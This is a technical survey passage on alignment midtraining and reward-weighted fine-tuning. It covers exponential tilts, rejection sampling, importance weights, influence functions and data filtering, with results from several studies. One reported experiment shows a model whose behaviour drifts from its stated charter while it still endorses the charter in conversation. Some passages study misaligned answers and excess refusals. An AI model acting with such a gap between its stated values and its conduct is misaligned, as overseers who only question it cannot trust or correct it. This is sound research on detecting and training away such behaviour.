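OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained models similar in size to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on about 340 million tokens of the same documents, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, with no safety training. On the original questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. In chat tests, documents about aligned and misaligned AI mostly helped by similar amounts. In agentic tests, where the model carries out a task by taking actions, neither kind made a difference on average. One possible explanation is that the documents make alignment more prominent to the model without teaching it to be aligned or misaligned.

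*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) tested models with up to about 110 billion parameters. The models chose crews for fictional trading ships, either by following a seven-rule charter or by maximising profit. The largest model was trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter and fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. It then followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. Both versions endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, so a developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

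Adding documents also had a weak effect on whether models followed rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. The largest model followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that was not trained on the charter. A developer who adds text should therefore search the fine-tuning data for examples that contradict the added text, and include demonstrations of as many wanted behaviours as possible.

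Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, substantially reduced misalignment in agentic tests. They trained the model on documents about its specification, a written account of how it should behave, and then did alignment fine-tuning. OpenAI's documents were stories and articles about other AI systems, and no alignment training followed. Either difference could explain why OpenAI's result was worse.

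Studies also disagree about when to add text. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of their pretraining documents. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless. In a model with 3 billion parameters, adding comments throughout pretraining improved choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas by 18 points over ordinary training. The improvement was only about 2 points in a smaller model trained on a fifth of the data. Comments added only in midtraining did not improve those choices, though they made the model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers. Tice and colleagues may have found late additions sufficient because their documents closely resembled their test questions.

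### Combining the methods

Developers mix these approaches. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal data out of the pretraining corpus, then training a separate safety model and distilling it into the final one. But the methods can interfere with each other. When Minder and colleagues set the loss on harmful documents to zero in their smaller model but still trained it on the comments about those documents, most of the improvement in following the written values disappeared. A developer who plans to add commentary on bad text should therefore test whether the model also needs to train on that text.

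None of these newer experiments includes a graded weight, so the comparison that Korbak and colleagues began is unfinished. To complete it, a developer would have to match the strength of the methods. For example, if a filter lowers the corpus's average toxicity from 1% to 0.2%, τ should be low enough to bring the weighted average to 0.2% too. The developer should also use the same batch size in every run. Korbak and colleagues filtered whole documents but labelled and weighted single sentences, so the developer should score single sentences in every condition.

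## Reward-weighted fine-tuning

Reward-weighted fine-tuning applies the tilt to the responses to each prompt instead of to a corpus of documents. It has four steps:

1. Collect one or more responses y to each prompt x, often by sampling them from the model itself.
2. Score each response with a reward model or an automatic check, which gives a reward r(x, y).
3. Multiply the log-likelihood of each response by exp(r/τ).
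4. Train the model to maximise the weighted total.

The base distribution is now p(y|x), the distribution that produced the responses, and each prompt has its own tilted distribution,

q(y|x) = p(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average weight of responses to x. This is also the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. A network may be unable to represent q exactly, so training looks for the nearest distribution m that it can represent, which mathematicians call a projection. As with weighted documents, the distance is KL(q‖m). For one prompt, it equals the average weighted loss over the sampled responses, −Σ p(y|x) (exp(r/τ)/Z(x)) log m(y|x), plus a term that the model cannot affect. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, derive a method for training simulated robots and animated characters this way.

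### Diversity

Minimising the forward KL divergence, KL(q‖m), forces the model m to cover every kind of response in the target q. Penalised reinforcement learning instead minimises the reverse divergence, KL(m‖q), which allows the model to leave some of them out.

Suppose the target opens half its emails with "Dear Professor" and half with "Hey mate", and a limited model has to pick each word independently of the other. Under forward KL, the model does best by picking each word half the time, so it covers both greetings but opens half its emails with "Dear mate" or "Hey Professor". Under reverse KL, it does best by always using the same correct greeting, which avoids these mismatches but loses the variety.

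Language models do see their earlier words, so the effect should be much weaker in practice. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, argue that it still matters, because a network that writes one token at a time cannot represent every tilted distribution. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using the same reward model for forward and reverse KL. GPT-4 judged the reverse-KL model's summaries better than the dataset's preferred ones 64% of the time, compared with 41% for forward KL and 52% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The forward-KL loss in this test compares several responses to a prompt and matches reward-weighted training only as the number of responses becomes very large, so the size of the gap may differ for reward-weighted training. The win rates also measure only quality,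 not diversity.

### Prompts with different average rewards

If the two responses to prompt A have rewards of 2 and 1, and the two responses to prompt B have rewards of 0 and −1, their unnormalized weights at τ = 1 are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, so prompt A gets 88% of the total weight. Prompt A may just be easier, or the reward model may rate every response to it higher, because training on comparisons between responses to the same prompt doesn't determine the constant added to each prompt's rewards.

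This would not affect a model that could fit every prompt perfectly, because multiplying all of one prompt's weights by the same number leaves the best distribution over its responses unchanged. But real models share parameters between prompts and train for a limited time, so the model would learn which response to A is better long before it learned which response to B is better. The table shows two fixes.

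| Response | Reward | Raw weight | Divided by Z(x) | exp(advantage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, better | 2 | 7.39 | 1.46 | 1.65 |
| A, worse | 1 | 2.72 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| B, better | 0 | 1.00 | 1.46 | 1.65 |
| B, worse | −1 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Dividing by Z(x) follows from the derivation and gives every prompt the same total weight, but it requires several responses per prompt. If a prompt has only one response, that response's weight equals the average, so the division gives 1 and the tilt disappears.

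The other fix is to subtract V(x), an estimate of the expected reward for prompt x, from the reward before exponentiating. The difference r − V is called the advantage, and the method is called advantage-weighted regression. In the table, V is 1.5 for prompt A and −0.5 for prompt B. A separate model can learn to predict V from the prompt, so this method works even with only one response per prompt.

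Each round of Peng and colleagues' algorithm samples new behaviour from the current model, adds it to a store of earlier samples, fits V to the whole store, and then trains the model on the store with weights of exp((r − V)/τ). They report that subtracting V greatly improved on plain reward-weighted regression. Subtracting the same number from all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change q, but it matters here because their training loss leaves out Z(x), which V partly replaces.

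V is an imperfect substitute. If a third prompt has rewards of 3 and −1, V is 1 and the weights are 7.39 and 0.14, which total 7.52, against 2.26 for A or B. Advantage weighting therefore gives more total weight to prompts whose rewards vary a lot. That can be useful, because the choice of response matters most for those prompts, but noise in the rewards also increases a prompt's weight. Peng and colleagues clip the largest weights to keep the gradients from exploding.

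### A variational version of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually needs a reward model, a reference model and a value model running alongside the one in training. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simplify RLHF as Reward-Weighted SFT*, replace it with weighted supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They call their method variational alignment with re-weighting, or VAR. Like the derivation above, it starts from the tilted optimum and minimises the forward KL, which gives the loss

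−E[(exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)) log m(y|x)],

where the average is over responses from the reference model p. To avoid sampling many responses to each prompt, they estimate Z(x) from the other examples in the training batch. For prompt i, they take every response in the batch, including those written for other prompts, and compute

Z(xᵢ) ≈ Σⱼ p(yⱼ|xᵢ) exp(r(xᵢ, yⱼ)/τ).

The weight on response i is its term in this sum divided by the total, so it lies between 0 and 1.

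Taken literally, this formula gives the reward little influence on the weight. For a question about Python, suppose the right response and a recipe each have 100 tokens, and the reference model gives them average log-probabilities of −1 and −3 per token. The right response is then exp(200) times as probable as the recipe, so its weight is almost exactly 1 whatever its reward, as in ordinary fine-tuning. If the right response has 400 tokens instead, its probability is exp(−400), far below the recipe's exp(−300), and its weight is close to 0. Averaging the log-probabilities over tokens would reduce both effects, but the formula doesn't do this. Sampling several responses to each prompt is a safer way to estimate Z(x).

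Du and colleagues compared VAR with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. They trained ten Llama and Qwen models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 8,500 examples and scored their answers to requests that test helpfulness and harmlessness. VAR got higher average rewards than DPO on all ten models when training started from the pretrained model, and on nine when it started from a fine-tuned one. For Llama-3.1-8B, VAR scored 62.1 and DPO 59.5 from the pretrained model, and 68.3 and 68.0 from the fine-tuned one.

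The reward model that scored these answers also supplied VAR's training rewards, which favours VAR. GPT-4's judgments are a better test. When training started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, VAR's win rate was 71% and DPO's was 49%. However, DPO may have been poorly tuned, since it left the largest Qwen model with a lower reward than before training.

On general benchmarks, VAR raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 61.8 to 68.4, while DPO lowered it to 57.4. The rise came mostly from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, where the score went from 29.3 to 61.4. The score on school mathematics fell from 86.1 to 74.3. VAR trained on the highest-rated of four responses to each prompt, and the main results include no score for ordinary fine-tuning on those responses. The results are good evidence that supervised training on well-chosen responses can compete with DPO, but they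 don't show that the reward weighting helps.

### Keeping only the correct responses

For mathematics and code, a program can often check whether a response is correct. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer samples several responses to each prompt, discards the incorrect ones and trains on the rest with equal weights. This method uses the 0-or-1 reward as the weight, and it is the limit of the exponential tilt as the temperature τ approaches 0. If a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, the target distribution is 40% correct at τ = 1, 93% at τ = 0.25 and 100% under rejection sampling. For graded rewards, the same limit keeps only the highest-scoring response to each prompt.

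Fine-tuning only on correct responses can also give easy prompts too much weight. If the model solves one question in all eight attempts and another in only one of eight, the easier question supplies eight times as much training data. Keeping the same number of correct responses for each prompt avoids this.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show how training on filtered data relates to maximising reward. Reinforcement learning without a penalty maximises the expected reward J = Σ m(y) R(y), where R is 0 or 1. The argument, which builds on earlier work in robotics, goes as follows:

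1. Rewrite J as an average over the responses that p produced: J = Σ p(y) u(y) R(y), where u(y) = m(y)/p(y).
2. For any positive u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1.
3. Therefore J ≥ Σ p(y) R(y) (1 + log m(y) − log p(y)).
4. The only part that depends on the model is Σ p(y) R(y) log m(y). This is the average log-likelihood of the successful responses times the success rate.

Ordinary supervised training on the successes maximises a lower bound on expected reward. The same argument applies to any non-negative reward. With exponential weights, it yields a lower bound on the expected value of exp(r/τ), which gives very high rewards more weight than r does.

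The bound is exact when the model equals p, and it loosens as the model's probabilities for successful responses move away from p's. Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with a choice between two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, and the left lever does so half the time. The data come from someone who picks at random and gets an average reward of 0.75. After filtering, the data contain twice as many right pulls as left ones, so a model trained on them pulls right two-thirds of the time. Its average reward is 0.83, and its bound is 0.79. A model that always pulled right would get a reward of 1, but its bound would be minus infinity, because it gives zero probability to the successful left pulls in the data.

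The filtered distribution describes what the original player did when successful, including lucky left pulls. That may suit a developer who wants to stay near the base distribution, but it won't suit one who wants the highest reward.

### Importance weights and anchors

To tighten the bound, Qin and Springenberg multiply each successful response's loss by q′(y)/p(y), where q′ is a slightly older copy of the model being trained. A response that has become more probable than it was under p gets more weight, which makes it more probable still. In the lever example, this feedback leads the model to pull right every time. It can also make a model collapse onto a few responses, so Qin and Springenberg clip or smooth the weights.

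Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked solutions written by Gemini. With importance weighting, the model solved 20 of the 30 problems (66.7%) on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 17 (56.7%) after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. On the first paper of the 2025 AIME, which has 15 problems, it solved 8 (53.3%) with importance weighting and 9 (60.0%) with ordinary fine-tuning. Over both years, the advantage of importance weighting is two problems in 45, which could easily be chance.

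In a test with a simulated kitchen robot, fine-tuning on a small filtered set scored 45.6. Most of the improvement came from using graded quality scores to sample that set in proportion to quality, which raised the score to 58.2. Adding importance weights raised it to 61.8. The standard deviation between runs was about 4.

*GFT* (2026) rewrites the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning as a policy gradient, the kind of update used in reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 only if the model reproduces the demonstration exactly, and the update is weighted by 1/m(y), where m(y) is the model's probability of producing the demonstration. This weight is very large when that probability is low. Another response, dynamic fine-tuning, cancels the weight by multiplying the loss by the model's own probability, usually token by token. This is an exponential tilt at τ = 1, with the model's log-probability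 as the score.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) proves that dynamic fine-tuning has a tighter bound than ordinary fine-tuning, but dynamic fine-tuning has the same feedback problem as importance weighting. The model concentrates on demonstrations it already finds likely and drifts away from its starting point. The paper adds a penalty of λ KL(base‖m), where the base is the model before fine-tuning. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of medical questions for Llama-2-7B trained on 10,000 examples, and on five sets of mathematics problems for Qwen2.5-7B trained on 100,000.

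| Method | Medicine | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 31.4% | 12.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 19.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with the KL penalty | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| Dynamic fine-tuning | 29.2% | 26.0% |
| Anchored fine-tuning | 42.0% | 30.5% |

The penalty alone did nothing useful, so the gain comes from combining it with the weights. In a separate table, dynamic fine-tuning scored 26.0% on the same medical questions, which suggests differences of two or three points on these questions mean little. Importance weighting scored 33.0%, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning, and took 8.3 hours instead of half an hour. Anchored fine-tuning took 0.65 hours but raised the memory required from 39 to 88 gigabytes. A version that trains only a small set of added parameters needed 41 gigabytes and scored 39.5%.

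Developers should be careful about using these weights for alignment, because they give little weight to anything to which the model assigns low probability, and that may include the behaviour a developer wants to instil. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on what the base model has already learned.

### One dataset or repeated rounds

With a fixed dataset, more training only brings the model closer to the same tilted distribution. In the lever example, the model would never pull right more than two-thirds of the time. If the model instead generates new pulls after each round and the developer filters them, the odds in favour of the right lever double every round. The average reward after one, two, three and four rounds is 0.83, 0.90, 0.94 and 0.97.

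Repeated rounds avoid extreme weights by splitting the tilt into steps, but they have no natural stopping point. Each round's base distribution is the previous round's output, so the model can end up giving a single response to each prompt, and it has more chances to exploit errors in the reward model. To prevent this, a developer can limit the number of rounds or add a KL penalty towards the original model. Peng and colleagues' store of earlier samples also slows the process, because the base distribution is then a mixture of past models.

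### Comparison with policy gradients

A policy-gradient method multiplies the gradient of each response's log-likelihood by the response's advantage, which can be negative. GRPO, a widely used example, samples a group of responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one response in a group of four is correct, it gets a weight of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning gives the correct response a weight of 1 and each failure 0. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) compares the two methods using the same prompts, group size, optimiser and KL penalty, so they differ only in how they treat failures and in whether the update is supervised.

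On fresh samples, reward-weighted fine-tuning and policy gradient methods are almost the same at first. The gradient of the log-likelihood averages zero over the model's own samples, so subtracting 1 from every weight leaves the expected update unchanged. At a high temperature, exp(A/τ) − 1 is close to A/τ, where A is the advantage, so the weighted update is approximately a policy gradient. The methods diverge when the model takes many steps on the same samples. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that training without negative examples tends to keep the model near the distribution that produced its data, which limits its progress before it needs new samples. Negative weights remove that limit but make training less stable because, as Du and colleagues note, a model can keep lowering its loss indefinitely by making a rejected response less probable.

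The experimental evidence is mixed. In Zhu and colleagues' medical test, GRPO scored 32.5% after 51 hours of training. DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, scored 42.3% after 22 hours, and anchored fine-tuning scored almost the same after 39 minutes. The ten-point gap between two such similar algorithms shows that these comparisons depend heavily on the version and settings of the reinforcement learning method.

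In *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 10,000 questions with expert solutions. They had the model attempt each question twice and multiplied the loss on the expert solution by 1 minus the share of correct attempts. This weight measures how much the model still has to learn, unlike a reward, which measures how good a response is. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems.

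| Model size | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weighted fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 22.0% | 24.2% | 24.2% | 36.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 56.4% | 52.2% | 57.4% | 59.4% |
| 4 billion | 69.6% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 71.4% |

GRPO did best on the two smaller models but was beaten on the largest. The supervised methods learned from a 235-billion-parameter model's solutions, whereas GRPO had only the model's own attempts, so the results in the table reflect differences in data source as much as in update rule. GRPO was also harder to run. Its reward collapsed to near zero at the learning rate the other methods used, and Wen and colleagues had to cut the rate to a tenth of that value.

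Failures seem to be most informative when the data vary in quality. Qin and Springenberg tested their importance-weighted method on three simulated walking and running tasks, using only recorded data. When the recordings covered a whole training run, from clumsy to competent, the best reinforcement learning method beat theirs on all three tasks, by 95.0 to 85.0 on one of them. When the recordings came from experts, their method was ahead on two tasks and about one point behind on the third.

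*Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (Padarha, 2025) describes a way to use incorrect responses in supervised training. A 7-billion-parameter teacher wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on all eight. Each response was weighted by exp(A/τ), normalized over the prompt's eight responses, where A is the advantage as GRPO computes it. On school mathematics, the student scored 91.5%, compared with 72.9% for a student trained only on the teacher's best responses and 88.6% for the teacher itself. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 23.6%, compared with 30.1% for the other student. The loss also included a penalty on incorrect responses, so the weights may explain only part of the gain in mathematics and the drop on MMLU-Pro.

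Developers can also use both approaches in sequence. In Zhu and colleagues' medical test, anchored fine-tuning followed by DAPO scored 44.1%, higher than either method alone. Ordinary fine-tuning followed by DAPO scored 40.2%, two points lower than DAPO alone.

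## Does the trained model follow the weights?

A tilt can change a model only where fitting one training example better means fitting another worse. Suppose a fine-tuning set contains one prompt with two different responses, weighted 3 and 1. No model can give both responses a probability of 1, so the loss is lowest when the model gives them 75% and 25%. If the two responses instead belong to different prompts, a large enough network can give each a probability of 1. Both losses are then zero, and any other positive weights would lead to the same fit. The earlier derivations still hold, but each prompt's distribution contains only one response, so tilting doesn't change it.

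Making one whole document more probable always makes others less probable, because the probabilities must sum to one, but this trade-off occurs mostly in the opening words. A network that had memorised a million documents could recognise most of them from the first sentence or two and predict the rest of each with near certainty. The weights would then affect little more than the probabilities of different openings.

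### Image classifiers

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other and trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). Early on, networks with more weight on dogs labelled more test images as dogs. The differences then shrank, and by the end the share labelled as dogs had no clear relation to the weights.

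On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label. Among models trained with the same weights but from different random starting points, 78% agreed. The first figure uses majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the randomness, so it isn't strictly comparable with the second. Even so, the choice of weights mattered little by then.

The effect took a long time to fade. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT for 3 or 4 epochs.

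An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect on the image classifiers. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, did too, though Byrd and Lipton could not explain why. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore the effect. Removing photographs from one class had a lasting effect, and weighting the loss to compensate did not cancel it.

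A simplified loss shows why the weights fade. Let u be the margin, the amount by which the network's output favours the correct label, and let the loss be exp(−u). With a tilt, the weighted loss is

exp(s/τ) exp(−u) = exp(−(u − s/τ)),

so the weight has the same effect as subtracting s/τ from the margin. For a weight of 256, that is ln 256, or about 5.5. Once the network classifies every example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by enlarging its parameters, which makes all the margins grow without limit. A fixed 5.5 then matters less and less. An L2 penalty stops this growth, while dropout does not.

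Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that if a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the boundary with the widest margin, whatever the weights. Their bound on the remaining distance to that boundary shrinks as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so the bound after a million steps is half the bound after a thousand. The weights affect only the speed, and training is fastest when they give more weight to examples near the boundary. If no straight boundary separates the classes, the weights determine the solution on the part of the data that the classifier cannot separate.

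The widest-margin boundary depends on where the examples lie, but not on how many copies of each there are. The effect of duplicating examples should therefore fade in the same way as the effect of weighting them, while removing examples can move the boundary permanently.

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment with three random seeds. By about epoch 230, all the weighted models labelled roughly half of the cat and dog test images as dogs. An L2 penalty restored some of the weights' effect when the classes were the same size, but made no difference when they were not. Vo also trained a linear model and a small neural network on points arranged in interlocking crescents, which no straight line can separate. After 10,000 epochs, the linear model still followed the weights, but the neural network, which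 could separate the crescents, did not.

Changing the weights during training may not help either. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve over ERM* shows that overparameterised models trained this way still end up close to models trained without weights, and that regularisation does not change this if it is too mild to affect training accuracy.

### Language models

Pretraining is much closer to the case where the model cannot fit the data. The network trains on most documents about once, and many different words can follow the same few words, so its loss stays well above zero. Here the theory predicts that the weights influence what the model learns. They also determine the size of each update, which matters in a run that ends long before the loss reaches its minimum.

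Weights are more likely to lose their effect in fine-tuning, especially over several epochs on a small set with one response per prompt, because the model can memorise every response regardless of its weight. Including several responses to each prompt helps preserve the effect because they compete for probability, and stopping early also helps. Weights can still work in fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues used them to avoid most of the damage from corrupted mathematics solutions.

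### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how some measure of a model's behaviour, f, would change if one training example z had slightly more weight. The formula is

I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

∇L(z) is the gradient of the example's loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The product −H⁻¹∇L(z) is the direction in which the extra weight would move the model's parameters, and multiplying it by ∇f gives the resulting change in behaviour. For a language model, H is far too large to invert, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC.

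Influence functions also predict the effect of a mild tilt. At a high temperature, each normalised weight is about 1 + (s − s̄)/τ, where s̄ is the average score. Averaging the predicted effects over all the examples gives

change in f ≈ Cov(s, I)/τ.

A mild tilt should therefore change a behaviour only if the scores correlate with the examples' influence on that behaviour. Scores can measure the text accurately without correlating with this influence.

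### Reweighting against rewriting

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions on abstention, which means declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four open-weight models for one epoch on 64,000 examples, without weight decay (a form of L2 penalty). For each model, they picked the 1,600 examples (2.5%) with the highest influence on abstention and the 1,600 with the lowest. They then doubled the weight of one of these sets, deleted it, or rewrote its responses, and retrained the model. For comparison, they made the same changes to random sets.

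Doubling and deleting training examples had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. The effects did not increase steadily with the size of the weight change or with the number of examples changed (800, 1,600 or 3,200).

Rewriting the same examples worked much better. Luo and colleagues replaced the chosen responses with abstentions, and the table shows how often each model then abstained on unanswerable questions.

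| Model | No change | Random examples | Highest influence | Lowest influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting responses to encourage answering reduced abstention. Rewriting more examples generally strengthened the effect, whether the rewrites encouraged answering or abstaining. Some of the increase in abstention was excessive caution. On OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68% when the lowest-influence examples were rewritten as abstentions.

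The pattern was similar for refusing harmful requests. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, OLMo2-7B scored 84.1% before any change. Doubling the weight of examples that should encourage refusal lowered the score to 81.6%, and doubling the weight of examples that should discourage refusal raised it to 86.3%. Both shifts are in the wrong direction, but they may be noise, since doubling the weight of a random set gave 85.3%. Rewriting the highest-influence examples to encourage compliance cut the score to 41.6%.

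### Poor scores or a weak intervention

Reweighting had weak effects, possibly because the influence scores picked the wrong examples, or because they picked the right ones but the weights changed too little to matter.

Doubling the weight of 2.5% of the data is a mild tilt. It raises those examples' share of the training from 2.5% to 4.9%, with a KL divergence of only 0.009 nats. A tilt at τ = 7.4 has the same divergence if the scores are normally distributed with σ = 1. Rewriting can add 1,600 explicit abstentions, which reweighting the original responses could not supply.

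Luo and colleagues favour this second explanation because rewriting the selected examples had more effect than rewriting random ones. That shows that the scores picked out relevant examples, but not that they correctly predicted which ones encourage abstention. Both ends of the ranking contained many unanswerable questions, and rewriting examples from either end as abstentions worked. On the smallest model, ranking by the size of the influence, ignoring its sign, also picked good targets for rewriting. The scores may therefore identify examples on the right subject but predict the effect of weighting them badly.

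A test on data with a known cause can help separate the two explanations. Rosser and Lee ran one in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026). They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and training on the mixture made a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They then used several scorers in turn to choose 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained the model each time.

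| How they chose what to remove | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations during fine-tuning | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Classifier on activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0% |

Removal worked completely when the scorer was good, so the weak results here came from poor scores. Influence functions barely beat random choice, which is evidence against relying on them in the abstention study too, although that study involved a different model and behaviour.

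Accurate scores were not enough to change most ordinary behaviours. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 25,000 examples and studied seven habits, including using bold text and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% or 25% of examples that a scorer ranked highest was generally no better than removing random ones. Under 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and a word such as "feelings", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model call users' feelings valid less often. In one test, they rewrote the training data to strip out the bold markers, and the model still used bold as often as before.

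Their best guess is that the model had already learned most of these habits before fine-tuning, and that almost any assistant-style data brings them out. All seven appeared to some extent after training only on coding problems or only on reasoning problems, although refusal did not increase. If the guess is right, no weighting of the fine-tuning data could remove such a habit, and the developer would have to intervene before fine-tuning.

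Refusal was the exception, since removing the highest-scoring examples did reduce it. Luo and colleagues saw little effect from deleting refusal-related examples, but they deleted only 2.5% of the data and selected those examples by influence. The larger amount of data removed, the better scorers, or both could explain the difference.

### Weights that change during training

Other experiments suggest that loss weights can help language models. *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ADAPT, which recalculates the weights as the model learns. ADAPT turns each example into an embedding (a list of numbers representing its content) and weights it by its similarity to a trusted validation set (*DataFlex*, 2026). The weight multiplies the example's loss, so it acts as a separate learning rate for that example, and the training set stays the same size.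 In both instruction tuning and pretraining, ADAPT generalised better across benchmarks than earlier online methods or selecting or mixing the data in advance, for the same amount of computation.

During fine-tuning, *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) first filters out unhelpful examples, then weights the rest so that their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient on the target data. With the same data budget, it consistently beat methods that only select examples.

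These results are compatible with the fading that Byrd and Lipton saw. Language model training usually stops before the model fits all its data, so weights that only change the speed of learning can still improve the finished model. ADAPT also adjusts weights across the whole training set, while Luo and colleagues changed 2.5% of theirs. But higher benchmark scores don't show that a developer can use weights to increase or decrease one chosen behaviour. Showing that requires tests that vary the strength and direction of the weighting and measure how the behaviour changes.

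### Checks on a tilted run

The most direct check compares a tilted model with one trained on the same data without weights. If both have learned their distributions, their log-probabilities for any document x should satisfy

log m_tilted(x) − log m_base(x) = s(x)/τ − log Z.

The developer can plot this difference against the score for a few thousand held-out documents and fit a line. The slope should be 1/τ. A slope of half that means the model has learned about half of the intended tilt, and a slope near zero means the weights have had no effect. Long documents make the difference noisy. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 nats and the scores have unit variance, 10,000 documents give the slope a standard error of about 0.1.

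This check covers only the text, so the developer also needs to measure the model's behaviour. Training separate models with uniform weights and with τ = 4, 2 and 1, for example, shows whether behaviour changes more as the tilt gets stronger. While the tilt is mild, halving τ should roughly double the change relative to the model trained with uniform weights. At low τ, though, the model may change simply because it is effectively learning from less data.

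A random-weight control can separate the effect of the scores from the effect of uneven weighting itself. The developer shuffles the weights among the documents and trains again, which breaks the link between weights and scores but keeps the effective sample size almost the same. Shuffling only among documents of similar length from the same source also keeps the weighted proportions of lengths and sources steady. Training on two or three different shuffles shows how much the result varies by chance.

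For a reversed-weight control, the developer trains with weights of exp(−s/τ), which should move the behaviour the other way. If the scores are skewed, the reversed run may need a different τ to match the original run's effective sample size. The two effects can differ in size. In Wettig and colleagues' experiments at τ = 2, favouring educational text helped much more than favouring the least educational text hurt. If both runs move the behaviour in the same direction, the scores are probably not the cause.

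The developer should repeat the measurements at several checkpoints, because results from a single checkpoint can be misleading. Luo and colleagues measured at ten checkpoints and found that rewriting high-influence examples often had a large effect early on that then faded, while the effect of rewriting low-influence examples could keep growing. In a run of several epochs, it also helps to track the training loss separately for documents with high and low weights. If both losses are approaching zero, the model is memorising the data and the effect of the weights will probably fade, so the developer should stop training earlier or remove the unwanted examples.

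## What happens to capabilities

A developer who tilts a corpus away from abuse usually wants the model to be as good at arithmetic, French and programming as it would have been without the tilt. Those abilities depend partly on the share of training each one gets, and the developer can calculate that share from the scores before training starts.

### How other features move

Let f be any numerical feature of a document, such as its length or the fraction of it that is computer code. Writing λ for 1/τ, the feature's average under the tilted distribution is

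F = Σ p(x) f(x) exp(λs(x)) / Z.

The derivative of F with respect to λ gives the effect of a slightly stronger tilt. It takes three steps.

1. Differentiating the sum on top multiplies each term by s(x). Dividing by Z then gives the average of f × s under the tilted distribution.
2. Differentiating Z and dividing by Z gives the average score under the tilted distribution.
3. The quotient rule combines the two: dF/dλ = average of (f × s) − (average of f) × (average of s).

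The right-hand side is the covariance of the feature with the score. As the tilt gets stronger, the feature's average therefore rises if the feature tends to be higher in high-scoring documents and falls if it tends to be lower in them.

If f and s are jointly normal, tilting leaves their covariance unchanged at ρσ_fσ, where ρ is their correlation, σ_f is the feature's standard deviation and σ is the score's. The feature's mean then moves at a constant rate as 1/τ increases, and its total shift is ρσ_fσ/τ.

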